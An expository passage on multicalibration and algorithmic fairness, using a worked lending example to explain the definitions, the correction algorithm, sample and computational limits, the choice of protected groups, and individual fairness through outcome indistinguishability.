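With multicalibration, a developer chooses a type of rule, such as any combination of up to four facts about an applicant, and the model's scores must be accurate in every reasonably large group that a rule of this type can describe. H is one of these groups because four facts define it: a night-time application, an old phone, a recent move and a long record of paid utility bills. A developer who tested the model only on hand-picked groups, such as men, women and several age bands, would miss H because nobody would think of picking it.

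### A type of rule in place of a list

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use C for the collection of groups to be protected, which can be enormous. If a lender holds 50 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are about 3.8 million possible combinations of answers to up to four of them, and every applicant fits about 250,000 of these descriptions. The groups need not be related to a protected attribute. A developer could also define them with small decision trees, which sort people by a short series of questions, or, at the extreme, with every rule that a computer can apply in a reasonable time.

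However, C cannot sensibly include every possible set of people. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who waits until the outcomes are known, then points to a set of people who did better than their scores. The model may not have accounted for something about them, or they may have been lucky. The applicants who happened to repay always form such a set, and only a perfect predictor could have given all of them the right score. The researchers therefore ask for accuracy only in groups that someone could have picked out from the data available when the model made its predictions.

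H meets this condition, but the 104 good borrowers in the rest of G do not if nothing in the data distinguishes them. H's members could complain about not being treated as individuals, and multicalibration thus supports much the same complaint.

### Accuracy on average and accuracy at every score

Suppose there are N people, and person i has a score xᵢ and a probability pᵢ* of repaying, given everything the lender could know about them. The tolerance α is the largest error the guarantee allows. The minimum group mass γ is the smallest share of the population a group in C may have. In the lending example, let α be 0.1 and γ be 0.01, so that C contains only groups of at least 100 applicants. H has 160 applicants, so it is large enough.

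A predictor is multiaccurate if, for every group S in C,

| average of xᵢ over S − average of pᵢ* over S | ≤ α

In words, the average score in each group is close to the true average. A predictor is multicalibrated if, for every group S in C and every score v,

| v − average of pᵢ* over the members of S who have score v | ≤ α

This requirement is stronger because the scores must be right separately for the people in S who score 0.60, those who score 0.70, and so on. The definition allows exceptions for up to a fraction α of each group, since sometimes only a few members share a score. With α at 0.1, the lender could give 16 people in H badly wrong scores and still meet the definition.

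Nobody can observe pᵢ*, because each person either repays or does not. But in a large group, the share of people who repay is usually close to the average of their probabilities, so the lender can estimate that average from its records.

The lender's scores pass if C contains only G, because the errors in the two parts of G cancel out, but they fail by 0.25 if C also contains H. Checking the whole population would not have helped either. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that a predictor that gives everyone the population's average is perfectly calibrated, even though it does not distinguish good risks from bad.

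A useless predictor can also satisfy multiaccuracy. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, described here with 20 features. A coin toss decides each of an applicant's 20 yes-or-no features, and the applicant repays exactly when the last one is "yes". The rules in C depend only on how many features are "yes". Among applicants with 12, the last feature is "yes" for 60%, so 60% repay. A predictor that gives a score of 1 when the first feature is "yes" and 0 when it is "no" also has an average score of 60% among these applicants, and its average score matches the repayment rate for every other count too. The predictor is therefore perfectly multiaccurate, even though the first feature has no connection with repayment. Multicalibration rules it out, because only half of the applicants who score 1 repay.

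*How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) studies a compromise between the two, in which predictors are multiaccurate on C and also calibrated over the whole population. The paper shows that this combination is much more powerful than multiaccuracy alone and only slightly harder to achieve. The combination would still miss some errors that multicalibration catches. If 240 people in one group repay less often than their score of 0.60 implies, and 240 people elsewhere with the same score repay more often, the two errors can cancel out in the population-wide check.

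Their paper also averages errors over the whole population instead of within each group. By this measure, the error for H is 0.25 × 1.6%, or 0.004, instead of 0.25. A tolerance of 0.1 would then permit any error in a group that makes up less than 10% of the population. Anyone who reads that a model is multicalibrated "to within 0.1" therefore needs to know which measure the developer used.

### Finding a gap and closing it

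Recalibrating the scores separately for each group fails when groups overlap. Okoroafor (2026) explains this in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, using the example of a hospital's risk score. Suppose the score is 0.1 too low for older patients and 0.1 too high for patients from a particular clinic. An older patient from that clinic with a score of 0.3 would get two new scores, 0.4 and 0.2. There are also usually far too many groups to recalibrate one at a time.

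Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead keep a single score for each person and correct it repeatedly:

1. Give everyone a starting score, such as 0.5.
2. For each group in C and each score, compare the score with the share of those people who had the outcome. Skip any combination with too few people.
3. If the gap is larger than α, add it to the scores of the people concerned (or subtract it, if their scores were too high). Keep all scores between 0 and 1.
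4. Repeat until there are no gaps larger than α.

Scores can take countless values, so the algorithm sorts them into bands, such as 0.60 to 0.70, and checks each band. At the end, it gives everyone in a band the band's average score. The procedure can also start from an existing model's scores. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) presents a version for multiaccuracy that needs only the model's predictions and a fairly small set of labelled data, so whoever makes the corrections does not have to know how the model works.

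To use the procedure, the lender needs repayment records for people like those in G. Suppose it obtained some by approving a trial group, and that these records show the true repayment rates. Suppose also that everyone in H has an 85% chance of repaying and everyone else in G has a 43.3% chance. This example omits the final averaging within bands. The last column of the table gives the sum of the squared differences between each person's score and their subgroup's rate.

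| | Score for H (160 people) | Score for the rest of G (240 people) | Summed squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 | 16.67 |
| After correcting H | 0.85 | 0.60 | 6.67 |
| After correcting the rest | 0.85 | 0.433 | 0 |

At the start, H contributes 160 × 0.25² = 10, and the rest of G contributes 240 × 0.1667² = 6.67. The first correction adds 0.25 to the scores in H, which puts all 160 people above the lender's threshold of 0.70. The second subtracts 0.167 from the scores in the rest of G, which remain below the threshold. The final averaging would not change these decisions, because H would stay between 0.80 and 0.90 and the rest of G between 0.40 and 0.50.

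The second correction does not need a rule that describes the rest of G. Once H has moved to 0.85, the other 240 members of G are the only ones who still score 0.60, so checking G at that score finds them. A multiaccuracy check could miss them. If C contained only G and H, the check would compare G's new average score of 0.70 with its repayment rate of 60%. The gap of 0.1 is within the tolerance, so the procedure would stop and leave the 240 with a score that is much too high.

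Whether the procedure helps H also depends on α. An α of 0.1 is strict enough, because any score within 0.1 of 0.85 is above the threshold. If α were 0.3, the procedure would have accepted H's original score, and the lender would have kept refusing everyone in H.

A real lender has to estimate the repayment rates from a sample. After the first correction, the sets of people that the algorithm checks depend on what it found earlier in that sample. If it keeps reusing the records, it can end up correcting for chance patterns in the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit what the algorithm learns from each check. It submits its current average score for a set of people and receives a new estimate only if that score is clearly wrong. Otherwise, it learns only that the score is close enough. Random noise in the answers also limits the influence of any one record.

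### Why the procedure stops

Correcting the scores for one group can make the average score for another group wrong. When H moved to 0.85, for example, the average score for G as a whole became too high. But the procedure cannot cycle forever, because every correction reduces the summed squared distance between the scores and the true probabilities.

Suppose the algorithm corrects a set of n people. Let dᵢ be pᵢ* − xᵢ, the amount by which person i's score is too low, and let δ be the average of dᵢ over the set. The correction adds δ to each score, so each dᵢ becomes dᵢ − δ. The summed squared distance falls by

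Σ dᵢ² − Σ (dᵢ − δ)² = 2δ Σ dᵢ − nδ² = nδ²

The last step uses Σ dᵢ = nδ. For H this gives 160 × 0.25², or 10, which matches the table. Individual members of a set may end up with worse scores, but the total for the set always improves. Keeping scores between 0 and 1 does no harm, since true probabilities lie in that range.

The algorithm makes a correction only when the gap is larger than α, so each correction reduces the total by more than nα². If everyone starts at 0.5, nobody's score is more than 0.5 from the truth, so the total starts at no more than N/4. The total can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop.

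For multiaccuracy, every set that the algorithm corrects is a whole group with at least γN members. The number of corrections is therefore less than

(N/4) ÷ (α²γN) = 1/(4α²γ)

With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.01, the limit is 2,500 corrections. The limit is higher for multicalibration because the algorithm divides each group by score and may have to correct much smaller sets. If there are ten bands and the algorithm ignores any set with less than 1% of its group's members, the limit is 250,000. Both limits are for the worst case and assume exact measurements, whereas the example needed two corrections.

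Neither limit depends on how many groups C contains. A lender could protect three million groups instead of three thousand without raising the maximum number of corrections, although finding each one would take longer. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude from this that a computer can score a new applicant without considering the millions of groups that needed no correction. It takes the starting score and goes through a list of corrections, such as "if the applicant is in H and the current score is in the band from 0.60 to 0.70, add 0.25".

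### Searching without checking every group

Finding each correction is the slow part. Checking 3.8 million groups in ten bands would take up to 38 million comparisons, and an auditor would have to start again whenever the scores changed. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a learning algorithm can do the search instead, because a group with a large gap is a pattern in the model's errors.

Suppose that G's 400 members are the only applicants with scores near 0.60. For each of them, the auditor subtracts the score from the outcome, which is 1 for repayment and 0 for default. Someone who repays has an error of 0.40, and someone who defaults has an error of −0.60. These errors average zero over G. The auditor looks for a rule that assigns +1 to people whose scores are too low and −1 to the others. To test a rule, it multiplies each person's error by the assigned number and takes the average,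 which is the rule's correlation with the errors. A rule that assigns +1 and −1 at random has a correlation of about 0. A rule that assigns +1 to applicants with a long record of paid bills and −1 to the rest has a correlation of 0.20.

A weak agnostic learner is an algorithm that can find such patterns. It has two positive thresholds, ρ and a usually smaller τ. Whenever some rule in C has a correlation above ρ, the learner must return a rule, not necessarily from C, with a correlation above τ. It is called weak because the rule it returns may be only slightly better than chance, and agnostic because it makes no assumption about how the outcomes came about.

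The algorithm can make progress with a rough rule. Suppose the learner returns a rule that assigns "plus" to 120 of the 160 people in H and, mistakenly, to 40 of the other 240. Its correlation is about 0.117. If the algorithm raises the "plus" scores and lowers the "minus" scores by that amount, the summed squared distance falls from 16.67 to 11.22. The lender would now approve 120 members of H and wrongly refuse the other 40, but their scores still contain a detectable error that later rounds can correct. Once the learner finds nothing in any band, no group in C has a large gap, provided that the scores in each band are right on average.

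Programmers can use familiar tools for the search. The method in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues) needs only an ordinary regression routine that minimises squared error. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method that fits small decision trees to the model's errors, with the model's current score as one of the features. A tree can then split people by score as well as by their other data, so it may find a group that no one suggested, such as people with scores near 0.60 who apply at night and pay bills. Each round's new scores become a feature for the next.

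The search cannot always be made fast. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a fast way of learning multicalibrated predictors would also provide a fast weak agnostic learner, which probably does not exist for some types of rule. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* similarly shows that repeated calls to an algorithm that produces multiaccurate predictors can find rules nearly as good as the best in C.

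### What the corrections do to accuracy

A lender might expect to pay for this protection with less accurate scores. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the cost is limited. Take any comparison class of predictors, such as all small decision trees or a single neural network that the lender already uses. There is a predictor that is multicalibrated on C and satisfies

its mean squared error − the mean squared error of the best predictor in the class < 6α

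Here "error" means the distance between a score and the true probability pᵢ*. The proof adds to C the sets of people to whom a comparison predictor gives similar scores. If the new predictor is calibrated in these groups too, then wherever its scores differ substantially from the comparison predictor's, they are closer to the truth. With exact calibration, the reduction in squared error equals the squared distance between the two predictors' scores. In the lending example, both are 16.67.

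The limit of 6α is loose. With α at 0.1 it is 0.6, but a predictor that gives everyone 0.5 never has a mean squared error above 0.25. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee of accuracy unless α is below about 0.04, and a lender would need an α of 0.005 to keep its loss below 0.03. The argument about why the procedure stops is more reassuring in practice. If a lender starts from its existing model, every exact correction reduces the squared error, so only the final averaging within bands could make the scores slightly worse.

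However, corrections based on a limited sample are not exact. In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) find a trade-off between calibration and overall error on finite data. Later corrections increasingly fit noise, so Ye and Li recommend stopping early. Haimovich and colleagues also found that good results on unseen data required early stopping. Ye and Li's simulations show why a lender cannot rely on overall accuracy instead. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, often had a lower overall error than a simple linear model but could be further off for particular subgroups.

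Many other fairness rules can require a decision-maker to give up accuracy even with unlimited data. Error-rate balance, for example, usually conflicts with calibration. A lender could equalise its rates of false refusals by turning down more good applicants outside G. No step of the multicalibration procedure would do this, because each step moves a group's scores towards its actual repayment rate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company that predicts genetic disorders. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, and nobody would benefit if the company lowered its Ashkenazi customers' estimated risk to match everyone else's. But the company should not give them all the same high estimate either. Multicalibration leaves the difference between the populations in place and requires the company to distinguish higher from lower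 risks within each. It also fits scores to the recorded outcomes as they are, which is more troubling when those outcomes reflect past injustice than genes.

Later work has shown that multicalibration is useful for decisions as well as for scores. Lenders with different profits and losses will want different thresholds. An omnipredictor is a predictor that lets each of them do about as well as the best rule in a comparison class, for a wide range of profits and losses. Researchers have proved that multicalibrated predictors are omnipredictors, so one set of scores can serve many lenders. But an omnipredictor need not be multicalibrated. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an omnipredictor's average score can be wrong by 0.25 or more over the entire population. A lender could therefore know that its model supports decisions about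 as good as those of every rule it was compared with, and still not know whether the scores are right for any group.

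## How data, computation and the choice of groups limit the guarantee

Two corrections repaired the lender's scores for G, but the example assumed that the lender's records showed the true repayment rates. In practice, a lender has to estimate these rates from a limited number of past loans. The smaller the errors it wants to rule out, the more loans it needs, and for a group the size of H it can need millions.

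### How many records the guarantee needs

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues gave the first bound. Their algorithm needs a number of records proportional to

log|C| / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

where |C| is the number of groups. With α at 0.1, γ at 0.01 and 3.8 million groups, this comes to about 4.8 billion records, ignoring constant factors. Their bound for multiaccuracy is much lower, at log|C| / (α²γ), or about 150,000 records.

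Later papers improved on the first bound but measured errors in different ways. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) converts their results to a common measure. For each group S in C, it adds up over all scores v

(share of all applicants who are in S and score v) × |v − their repayment rate|

The multicalibration error, ε, is the total for the worst group. By this measure, the original algorithm needs about 1/ε⁷ records, and methods from 2022 and 2023 need about 1/ε⁴. The paper proves that about 1/ε³ records are enough, even if the number of groups grows as a power of 1/ε, and that in the worst case no method can manage with fewer. ("About" leaves out logarithmic factors.)

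The exponent of 3 comes from a trade-off between two errors. Suppose a lender with n records sorts its scores into K bands. Rounding each score to its band creates an error of about 1/K, and estimating K repayment rates at once creates an error of about √(K/n), so adding bands reduces the first error but increases the second. With a million records and 100 bands, both errors are about 0.01.

Plain calibration needs only about 1/ε² records, because a lender can satisfy it by estimating one average and giving it to everyone. Calibration on a fixed list of groups also needs about 1/ε² records, because the lender can divide applicants into cells by which listed groups they belong to and give each cell its own average. But k overlapping groups can create 2^k cells, and each cell needs its own records. At an ε of 0.004, this approach no longer needs fewer records than the general method after about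 eight groups.

### Why no method can do better

The proof of the lower limit uses a constructed case in which good scores would reveal a secret code. There are m equally common types of applicant, and repayment rates rise in steps from one type to the next. Small variations in the steps, of about 1/m, encode the secret. C contains a few groups, chosen so that combinations of them can approximate any division of the types into those with lower and those with higher repayment rates.

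Because the rates keep rising, any given score, such as 0.60, is too high only for types in the lower part and too low only for types in the upper part. The groups in C separate the two parts, so opposite errors cannot cancel out as they did in G. A predictor that is multicalibrated on C must therefore be accurate for nearly every type, and anyone with accurate enough rates can read the code.

The code contains about m bits of information, but changing a repayment rate by 1/m hardly affects who repays, so each record reveals only about 1/m² of a bit. The lender therefore needs about m ÷ (1/m²), or m³, records to read the code. The scores reveal the code once their error, ε, falls below roughly 1/m. At that threshold m is about 1/ε, so the lender needs about 1/ε³ records. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) establishes the same exponent for a forecaster who scores cases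 one at a time while an adversary chooses the next case.

### Identical people, identical scores

The first methods to reach 1/ε³ produced predictors that picked scores partly at random, so two applicants with identical data could get different scores. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, show why a lender can't always fix this by drawing a score once for each set of applicant data and reusing it. Suppose half of all applicants are of a type that never repays and the other half are of a type that always repays. A predictor gives each applicant of the first type a score of 1/3 with probability 2/3, and a score of 2/3 otherwise. It reverses these probabilities for the second type. A third of the people who score 1/3 then repay, as do two thirds of those who score 2/3, so the predictor is calibrated. But if all applicants of a type must get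 the same score, either 1/3 or 2/3, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

Their solution is to restrict the random choice more tightly for combinations of features that appear often in the records, before fixing the results. Identical people then get identical scores, and the number of records is proportional to

(1/ε + log|C|) / ε²

At an ε of 0.004, 1/ε is 250, while log|C| for 3.8 million groups is about 15. Protecting millions of groups therefore adds about 6% to the number of records needed.

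A lender could also settle for calibrated multiaccuracy, which combines multiaccuracy on C with calibration over the whole population. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) prove in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* that this takes about 1/ε^2.5 records if the scores may be partly random, and more if they must be deterministic. Predicting more quantities requires more records. According to *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), a model that predicts both an average and the typical deviation from it needs about 1/ε⁴ records.

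### Small groups

The common measure weights each group's error by the group's size, so H's error counts as only 0.004. A lender could truthfully report a multicalibration error of 0.01 and still give everyone in H a score of 0.60. To rule out this error in H, the lender would have to bring ε below 0.004.

| Guarantee | Order of magnitude | Records at ε = 0.01 | Records at ε = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
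| Plain calibration | 1/ε² | 10,000 | 62,500 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, partly random scores | 1/ε^2.5 | 100,000 | 990,000 |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 1 million | 15.6 million |
| Multicalibration of an average and the deviation from it | 1/ε⁴ | 100 million | 3.9 billion |

These figures are worst-case orders of magnitude that ignore constants and logarithms, and H is far from the worst case. Suppose the lender had outcomes for all 10,000 applicants. If each of the 160 people in H really had a 60% chance of repaying, the probability that 136 or more would repay is less than one in 100 billion. Even a search through 3.8 million groups in ten score bands would hardly ever find such a large gap by luck. Smaller gaps are much harder to distinguish from chance. In a group of 100 people, luck produces a gap of 0.15 or more about 0.3% of the time. If all 38 million combinations of group and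 band contained 100 people, the lender would get more than 100,000 false alarms.

The original definition counts H's error as the full 0.25, but it excludes groups smaller than γ, so a lender that set γ at 2% would leave H out. A lender could get similar protection from the weighted measure by choosing a smaller ε. To keep the average error within 0.1 in every group that makes up at least 1% of applicants, it would need an ε of 0.001, and therefore about a billion records. Halving the minimum group size would multiply the number of records by eight, compared with only 2.8 in the original bound, so the newer result is not better in every respect.

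*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports a measure that divides each group's error by the group's share of the population and then takes the largest result. H's error would count in full despite H's small size, but so would chance variation in every other small group.

A minimum group size also affects some people more than others. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) sort the 45,222 people in Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, by ten characteristics. Among non-white people, 37% belong to a set of 25 or fewer who match on all ten, compared with 9% of white people. Sets of at least 100 include 25% of non-white people and 75% of white people. Everyone also belongs to broader groups that would meet a minimum size, but a broader group's average could hide an error confined to one of the smaller sets.

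### Searching for the errors

A lender may have enough data to reveal an error but too little computing power to find it. If the lender allowed rules that combine up to ten of its 50 yes-or-no facts instead of four, C would grow from 3.8 million groups to about 12 trillion. The lender would need few additional records, because log|C| would only double, from 15 to 30, but checking every group would take about three million times as long.

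A weak agnostic learner, which looks for a rule that correlates with the errors, can replace this search. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show how a fast method for multicalibration could in turn serve as such a learner. Suppose each person has a label between −1 and +1, and some rule in C correlates with the labels. If the average label is clearly above or below zero, or if the rule picks out very few people, guessing the same label for everyone works. Otherwise, the learner trains a predictor of the labels that is multicalibrated on C, then guesses +1 for everyone with a positive score and −1 for everyone else.

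The guesses work because the labels in the rule's group average well above zero, so the scores there must also average well above zero. Calibration also means that people who score 0.3 have labels averaging about 0.3, so the sign of a score is right on balance. If a rule has a correlation of 0.5 with the labels, and α and γ are both 0.01, the theorem guarantees guesses with a correlation of only 0.085, which is enough for a weak agnostic learner.

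The two problems are therefore about equally hard, and an example from cryptography shows how hard they can be. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to answer "yes" or "no" to any input, and nobody without the key can tell its answers from coin tosses in a reasonable time. Let C contain one group for each possible key, made up of the people for whom the function answers "yes" with that key. Suppose that everyone in one of these groups repays and everyone else defaults. A multicalibrated predictor would have to give nearly everyone in that group a score close to 1, so a fast way of training it would break the pseudorandom function. If such functions are secure, every general method for multicalibration needs computing time that grows at least as fast as some fixed power of |C|. In this example, the number of records needed grows in proportion to the length of the key, while the computing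 time grows exponentially with it.

The theorem rules out a method that is fast for every possible C, but a method could still be fast for the groups a lender cares about. Real borrowers' repayments are unlikely to follow a cipher, and a computer can check 3.8 million groups one by one.

Using a learning algorithm instead of a complete list can also require more data. Okoroafor measures the richness of C by its VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of people whom the rules in C can divide in every possible way. A method that goes through the whole class needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε² records, while one that uses only a learning algorithm needs about d/ε³, at least when d is about 1/ε or more. With d at 250 and ε at 0.004, the first method needs about 31 million records and the second about 3.9 billion.

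A regulator checking a finished predictor can face a harder problem than the company that trained it. The regulator has to find the group whose errors add up to the most across all scores. The error at each score can be positive or negative, so m scores allow 2^m patterns of signs, and Okoroafor's exact method runs the learning algorithm once for each pattern. Ten scores require 1,024 runs, which is manageable, but 100 scores would require more runs than any computer could complete. Okoroafor proves that even a close approximation is NP-hard for some classes, so a fast general method almost certainly does not exist.

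The regulator could instead test for swap multicalibration, a stricter standard, by searching for the worst group separately at each score. This takes only 2m runs. A predictor that passes this test also meets the ordinary standard, but one that fails might still meet it.

### What the records leave out

If the lender had never asked about utility bills, no rule could pick out H, and the best available score for everyone in G would be 0.60. The predictor would be accurate for every part of G that the lender's data could describe, but the lender would still refuse the 136 people in H who would have repaid. A company can therefore make multicalibration easier to achieve by recording less about people. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and mention the extreme case in which the only recorded fact about people is that they belong to a disadvantaged group.

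O'Neill and Costello found a clear example in COMPAS, a dataset about whether criminal defendants reoffend. It contains 126 non-white men aged 25 to 45, all charged with misdemeanour battery and all recorded as having one to five previous offences and none as juveniles. Within two years, 45% of them had reoffended. A score of 0.45 would be perfectly calibrated for these men, but it would not help a judge tell which of them would reoffend.

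In the Adult data, half of all people belong to sets in which everyone matches on all recorded characteristics and the evidence rules out both "yes for everyone" and "no for everyone". O'Neill and Costello conclude that the recorded variables may be insufficient for reliable predictions about much of that population. Their test concerns yes-or-no answers, so a calibrated score may still be possible, but it can leave these people undistinguished from others in their set.

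*Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) describes a method for when the data don't record membership of a group that people already care about. In one experiment, the researchers removed sex from data on public health insurance and estimated membership of groups such as Black women from the remaining features. Without seeing who belonged to the true groups, they could certify that the original model's multicalibration error was at most about 0.25. After they corrected the model using the estimated groups, the certified limit fell to about 0.09. The method requires knowing which groups to estimate and how often the estimates are wrong, so it would not help a lender that had never thought of H.

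### Who chooses the groups

Multicalibration can protect H without anyone naming it, but someone still has to choose the features and the type of rule that define C. If the lender had allowed rules with up to three facts instead of four, C would have contained about 160,000 groups, including G but not H. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) points out that the choice of groups is independent of how calibration is defined, so the theory of calibration does not settle which groups to include.

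The people who build models may not know which groups to choose either. *MCGrad* (2025), a report on multicalibration in commercial systems, says that many engineers struggled to define protected groups and had no guidelines. Its developers concluded that a successful method must take over this task, and theirs uses decision trees to search for groups. Someone must still choose which features the trees can use, how many splits they can make and the minimum group size.

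O'Neill and Costello argue that multicalibration's guarantees apply only to groups that someone specified in advance or that the auditor caught, so large parts of the population escape scrutiny. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) also warns that the method can overlook groups nobody chose.

O'Neill and Costello's criticism applies to much current practice. They cite experiments with a leading method that used at most three attributes, such as race, gender and type of insurance, and covered between 14 and 28 combinations. The criticism applies less well to the theory. A developer can specify 3.8 million groups by choosing one type of rule, and if a complete search finds no large error, the guarantee covers all of them, including those that never needed a correction. The number of checks grows with the number of groups, but the number of corrections does not, so their claim that more groups require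 more iterations is only partly right. Their objection is strongest when the auditor is a learning algorithm that may miss errors, because its failure to find any then proves little.

Their own method checks every combination of the recorded characteristics, which for the Adult dataset means 81,380 groups in addition to the exact matches. But they had already chosen to put everyone aged 25 to 60 into one age category and all non-white people into one race category. An error that affected only people in their late twenties, or only one ethnic minority, would not match any group in the search.

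If lenders choose C themselves, they have an incentive to pick a small collection of simple groups, which is easier to check and satisfy. A regulator could require that every feature a model uses for scoring also be available to the auditor, and could set a minimum complexity for the rules. That would prevent a lender from lowering people's scores because of their phones while leaving phones out of the audit. It would not force the lender to collect utility records, so the regulator would also have to decide which facts a responsible lender should consider.

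People outside the company could contribute too, if it published its features and type of rule. A debt charity that suspected lenders of undervaluing utility payments could check whether C contained the right group and, if not, ask the lender to add it. Adding one group to millions would hardly change how much data the lender needs in total. But to learn how people in that group repay, the lender would still have to lend to some of the applicants it now refuses.

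## What a guarantee for groups says about one person

Suppose the lender approves all 10,000 applicants for one year as a trial and records who repays. The next year Nadia applies at night, on an old phone, soon after moving. She has a long record of paid utility bills, so she belongs to H, and 85% of last year's applicants in H repaid. But she has also just changed jobs, and of the 300 applicants last year who had done the same, 165 (55%) repaid. At a threshold of 0.70, the lender approves Nadia if it uses the rate for H and refuses her if it uses the rate for job changers.

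### One person, several repayment rates

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A probability estimated from records is the rate in some group of people, the reference class, and everyone belongs to many such groups. Comparing Nadia only with people who share both facts doesn't solve the problem, because there were only eight of them, too few for a reliable estimate.

| Group that includes Nadia | People last year | Share who repaid | Underlying rates that fit the records (95% interval) |
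|---|---|---|---|
| G | 400 | 60% | 55% to 65% |
| H | 160 | 85% | 79% to 90% |
| Job changers | 300 | 55% | 49% to 61% |
| H and job changers | 8 | 62.5% | 31% to 86% |

A traditional rule, dating back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest group with reliable statistics. This rule does not help here, because H and the job changers both have reliable statistics and neither group contains the other.

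Judging a person by a badly chosen class can also insult them. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) retells a story by the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member of a Washington club. A white woman at the club handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black, but they all wore uniforms and Franklin did not.

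Many writers on fairness say that if scores are calibrated within groups, a given score "means the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that this assumes an answer to the reference class problem. In Hu's example, an algorithm gives Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, a risk score of 8 out of 10. Among people with that score, the predicted outcome occurs for 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of 20-year-old white women. Although the scores are calibrated by race and by age, that does not settle what Emily's score means.

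Multicalibration restricts the possible scores, since they must fit both H and the job changers, but it can still allow very different scores for Nadia. Suppose two predictors are exactly right about everyone except the eight people, including Nadia, who belong to both groups. One predictor gives those eight 0.85 and the other gives them 0.55. With α at 0.1 and a minimum group size of 100, both predictors are multicalibrated, because the definition allows errors on up to a tenth of each group, which is at least ten people.

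Hu accepts that calibration in more groups may make predictions more accurate, but thinks it clarifies what a person's score means only to the extent that it comes close to solving the reference class problem. Anyone who had a general solution to that problem could look up the rate in each person's correct class and would not need calibration to interpret the score. This is a good objection to reading 0.85 as a fact about Nadia, but it does not weaken H's complaint about the score of 0.60, which was far off for the group.

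### Treating similar people similarly

Individual fairness compares people directly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from a measure of distance, d, which is 0 for two people who are alike for the purpose at hand and 1 for two who are entirely different. For a lender that either approves or refuses, their condition is that for every two applicants x and y

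| chance that the lender approves x − chance that it approves y | ≤ d(x, y)

If the distance between Nadia and another applicant is 0.05, and the lender would approve the other applicant 90% of the time, it must approve Nadia at least 85% of the time. A fixed threshold usually breaks this rule. With a threshold of 0.7, the lender approves someone who scores 0.71 and refuses someone who scores 0.69, although the two are nearly identical. To comply, the lender would have to decide partly at random near the threshold, with a chance of approval that rises gradually with the score. Refusing everybody would also comply, so the method looks for the compliant decisions that cost the lender least.

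Somebody has to supply the measure d. Dwork and colleagues want it to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. They admit that one of the hardest parts of their approach is justifying the assumption that such a measure is available. It can't simply be derived from the maxim that like cases deserve like treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the maxim could require the same score for people who are equally risky, or equal risk among people with the same score, and that these requirements can conflict.

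For loans, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest that the natural distance between two people is the difference between their true probabilities of repaying. That measure is sensible, but nobody knows Nadia's true probability. An existing credit score is easier to obtain, but its mistakes may carry over into the distance. Under the lender's old score, a member of H would count as quite different from an equally reliable daytime applicant, so the rule would permit the refusal.

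### Why richer groups never reach the individual

*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2018) looks for a guarantee between one for groups and one for each individual. A panel of experts judges the distance between the two people in each of a sample of pairs. The developer chooses a large collection of sets of pairs. In every set, the average difference in scores must not exceed the average distance by more than a small tolerance.

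One comparison might pair members of H with daytime applicants who also have long records of paid bills. Suppose the average distance in these pairs is 0.01 and the tolerance is also 0.01. The scores can then differ by at most 0.02 on average, so at most a fifth of the pairs can differ by more than 0.10, since otherwise the average would be above 0.02. A guarantee about the average therefore protects most of the individuals in the comparison, and a richer collection contains more comparisons of this kind.

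Multicalibration also gets closer to a guarantee for individuals as C grows. If C allowed rules with five facts and the minimum group size were small enough, the overlap between H and the job changers would be its own group. In the limit, every person would be a group, and the only accurate score for Nadia would be her true probability.

The lender cannot reach that limit with any finite sample. Nadia will either repay or default, and a single outcome is not enough to distinguish a probability of 0.85 from one of 0.55. The lender's 50 yes-or-no facts allow about 1.1 quadrillion exact descriptions, most of which will never fit any applicant. Kim and colleagues face the same obstacle with pairs. Ten thousand applicants form about 50 million pairs, and if the measure of distance can be anything, a sample of pairs gives no information about the rest.

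### Outcomes that an observer cannot tell apart

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, set a standard for scores that does not require knowing anyone's true probability. For each applicant, a computer tosses a weighted coin that comes up "repays" with a probability equal to the score. An observer sees an applicant together with either the real outcome or the simulated one, applies a test and answers "yes" or "no". The predictor is outcome indistinguishable if, for every test in a chosen class,

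| share of "yes" on real outcomes − share of "yes" on simulated outcomes | ≤ ε

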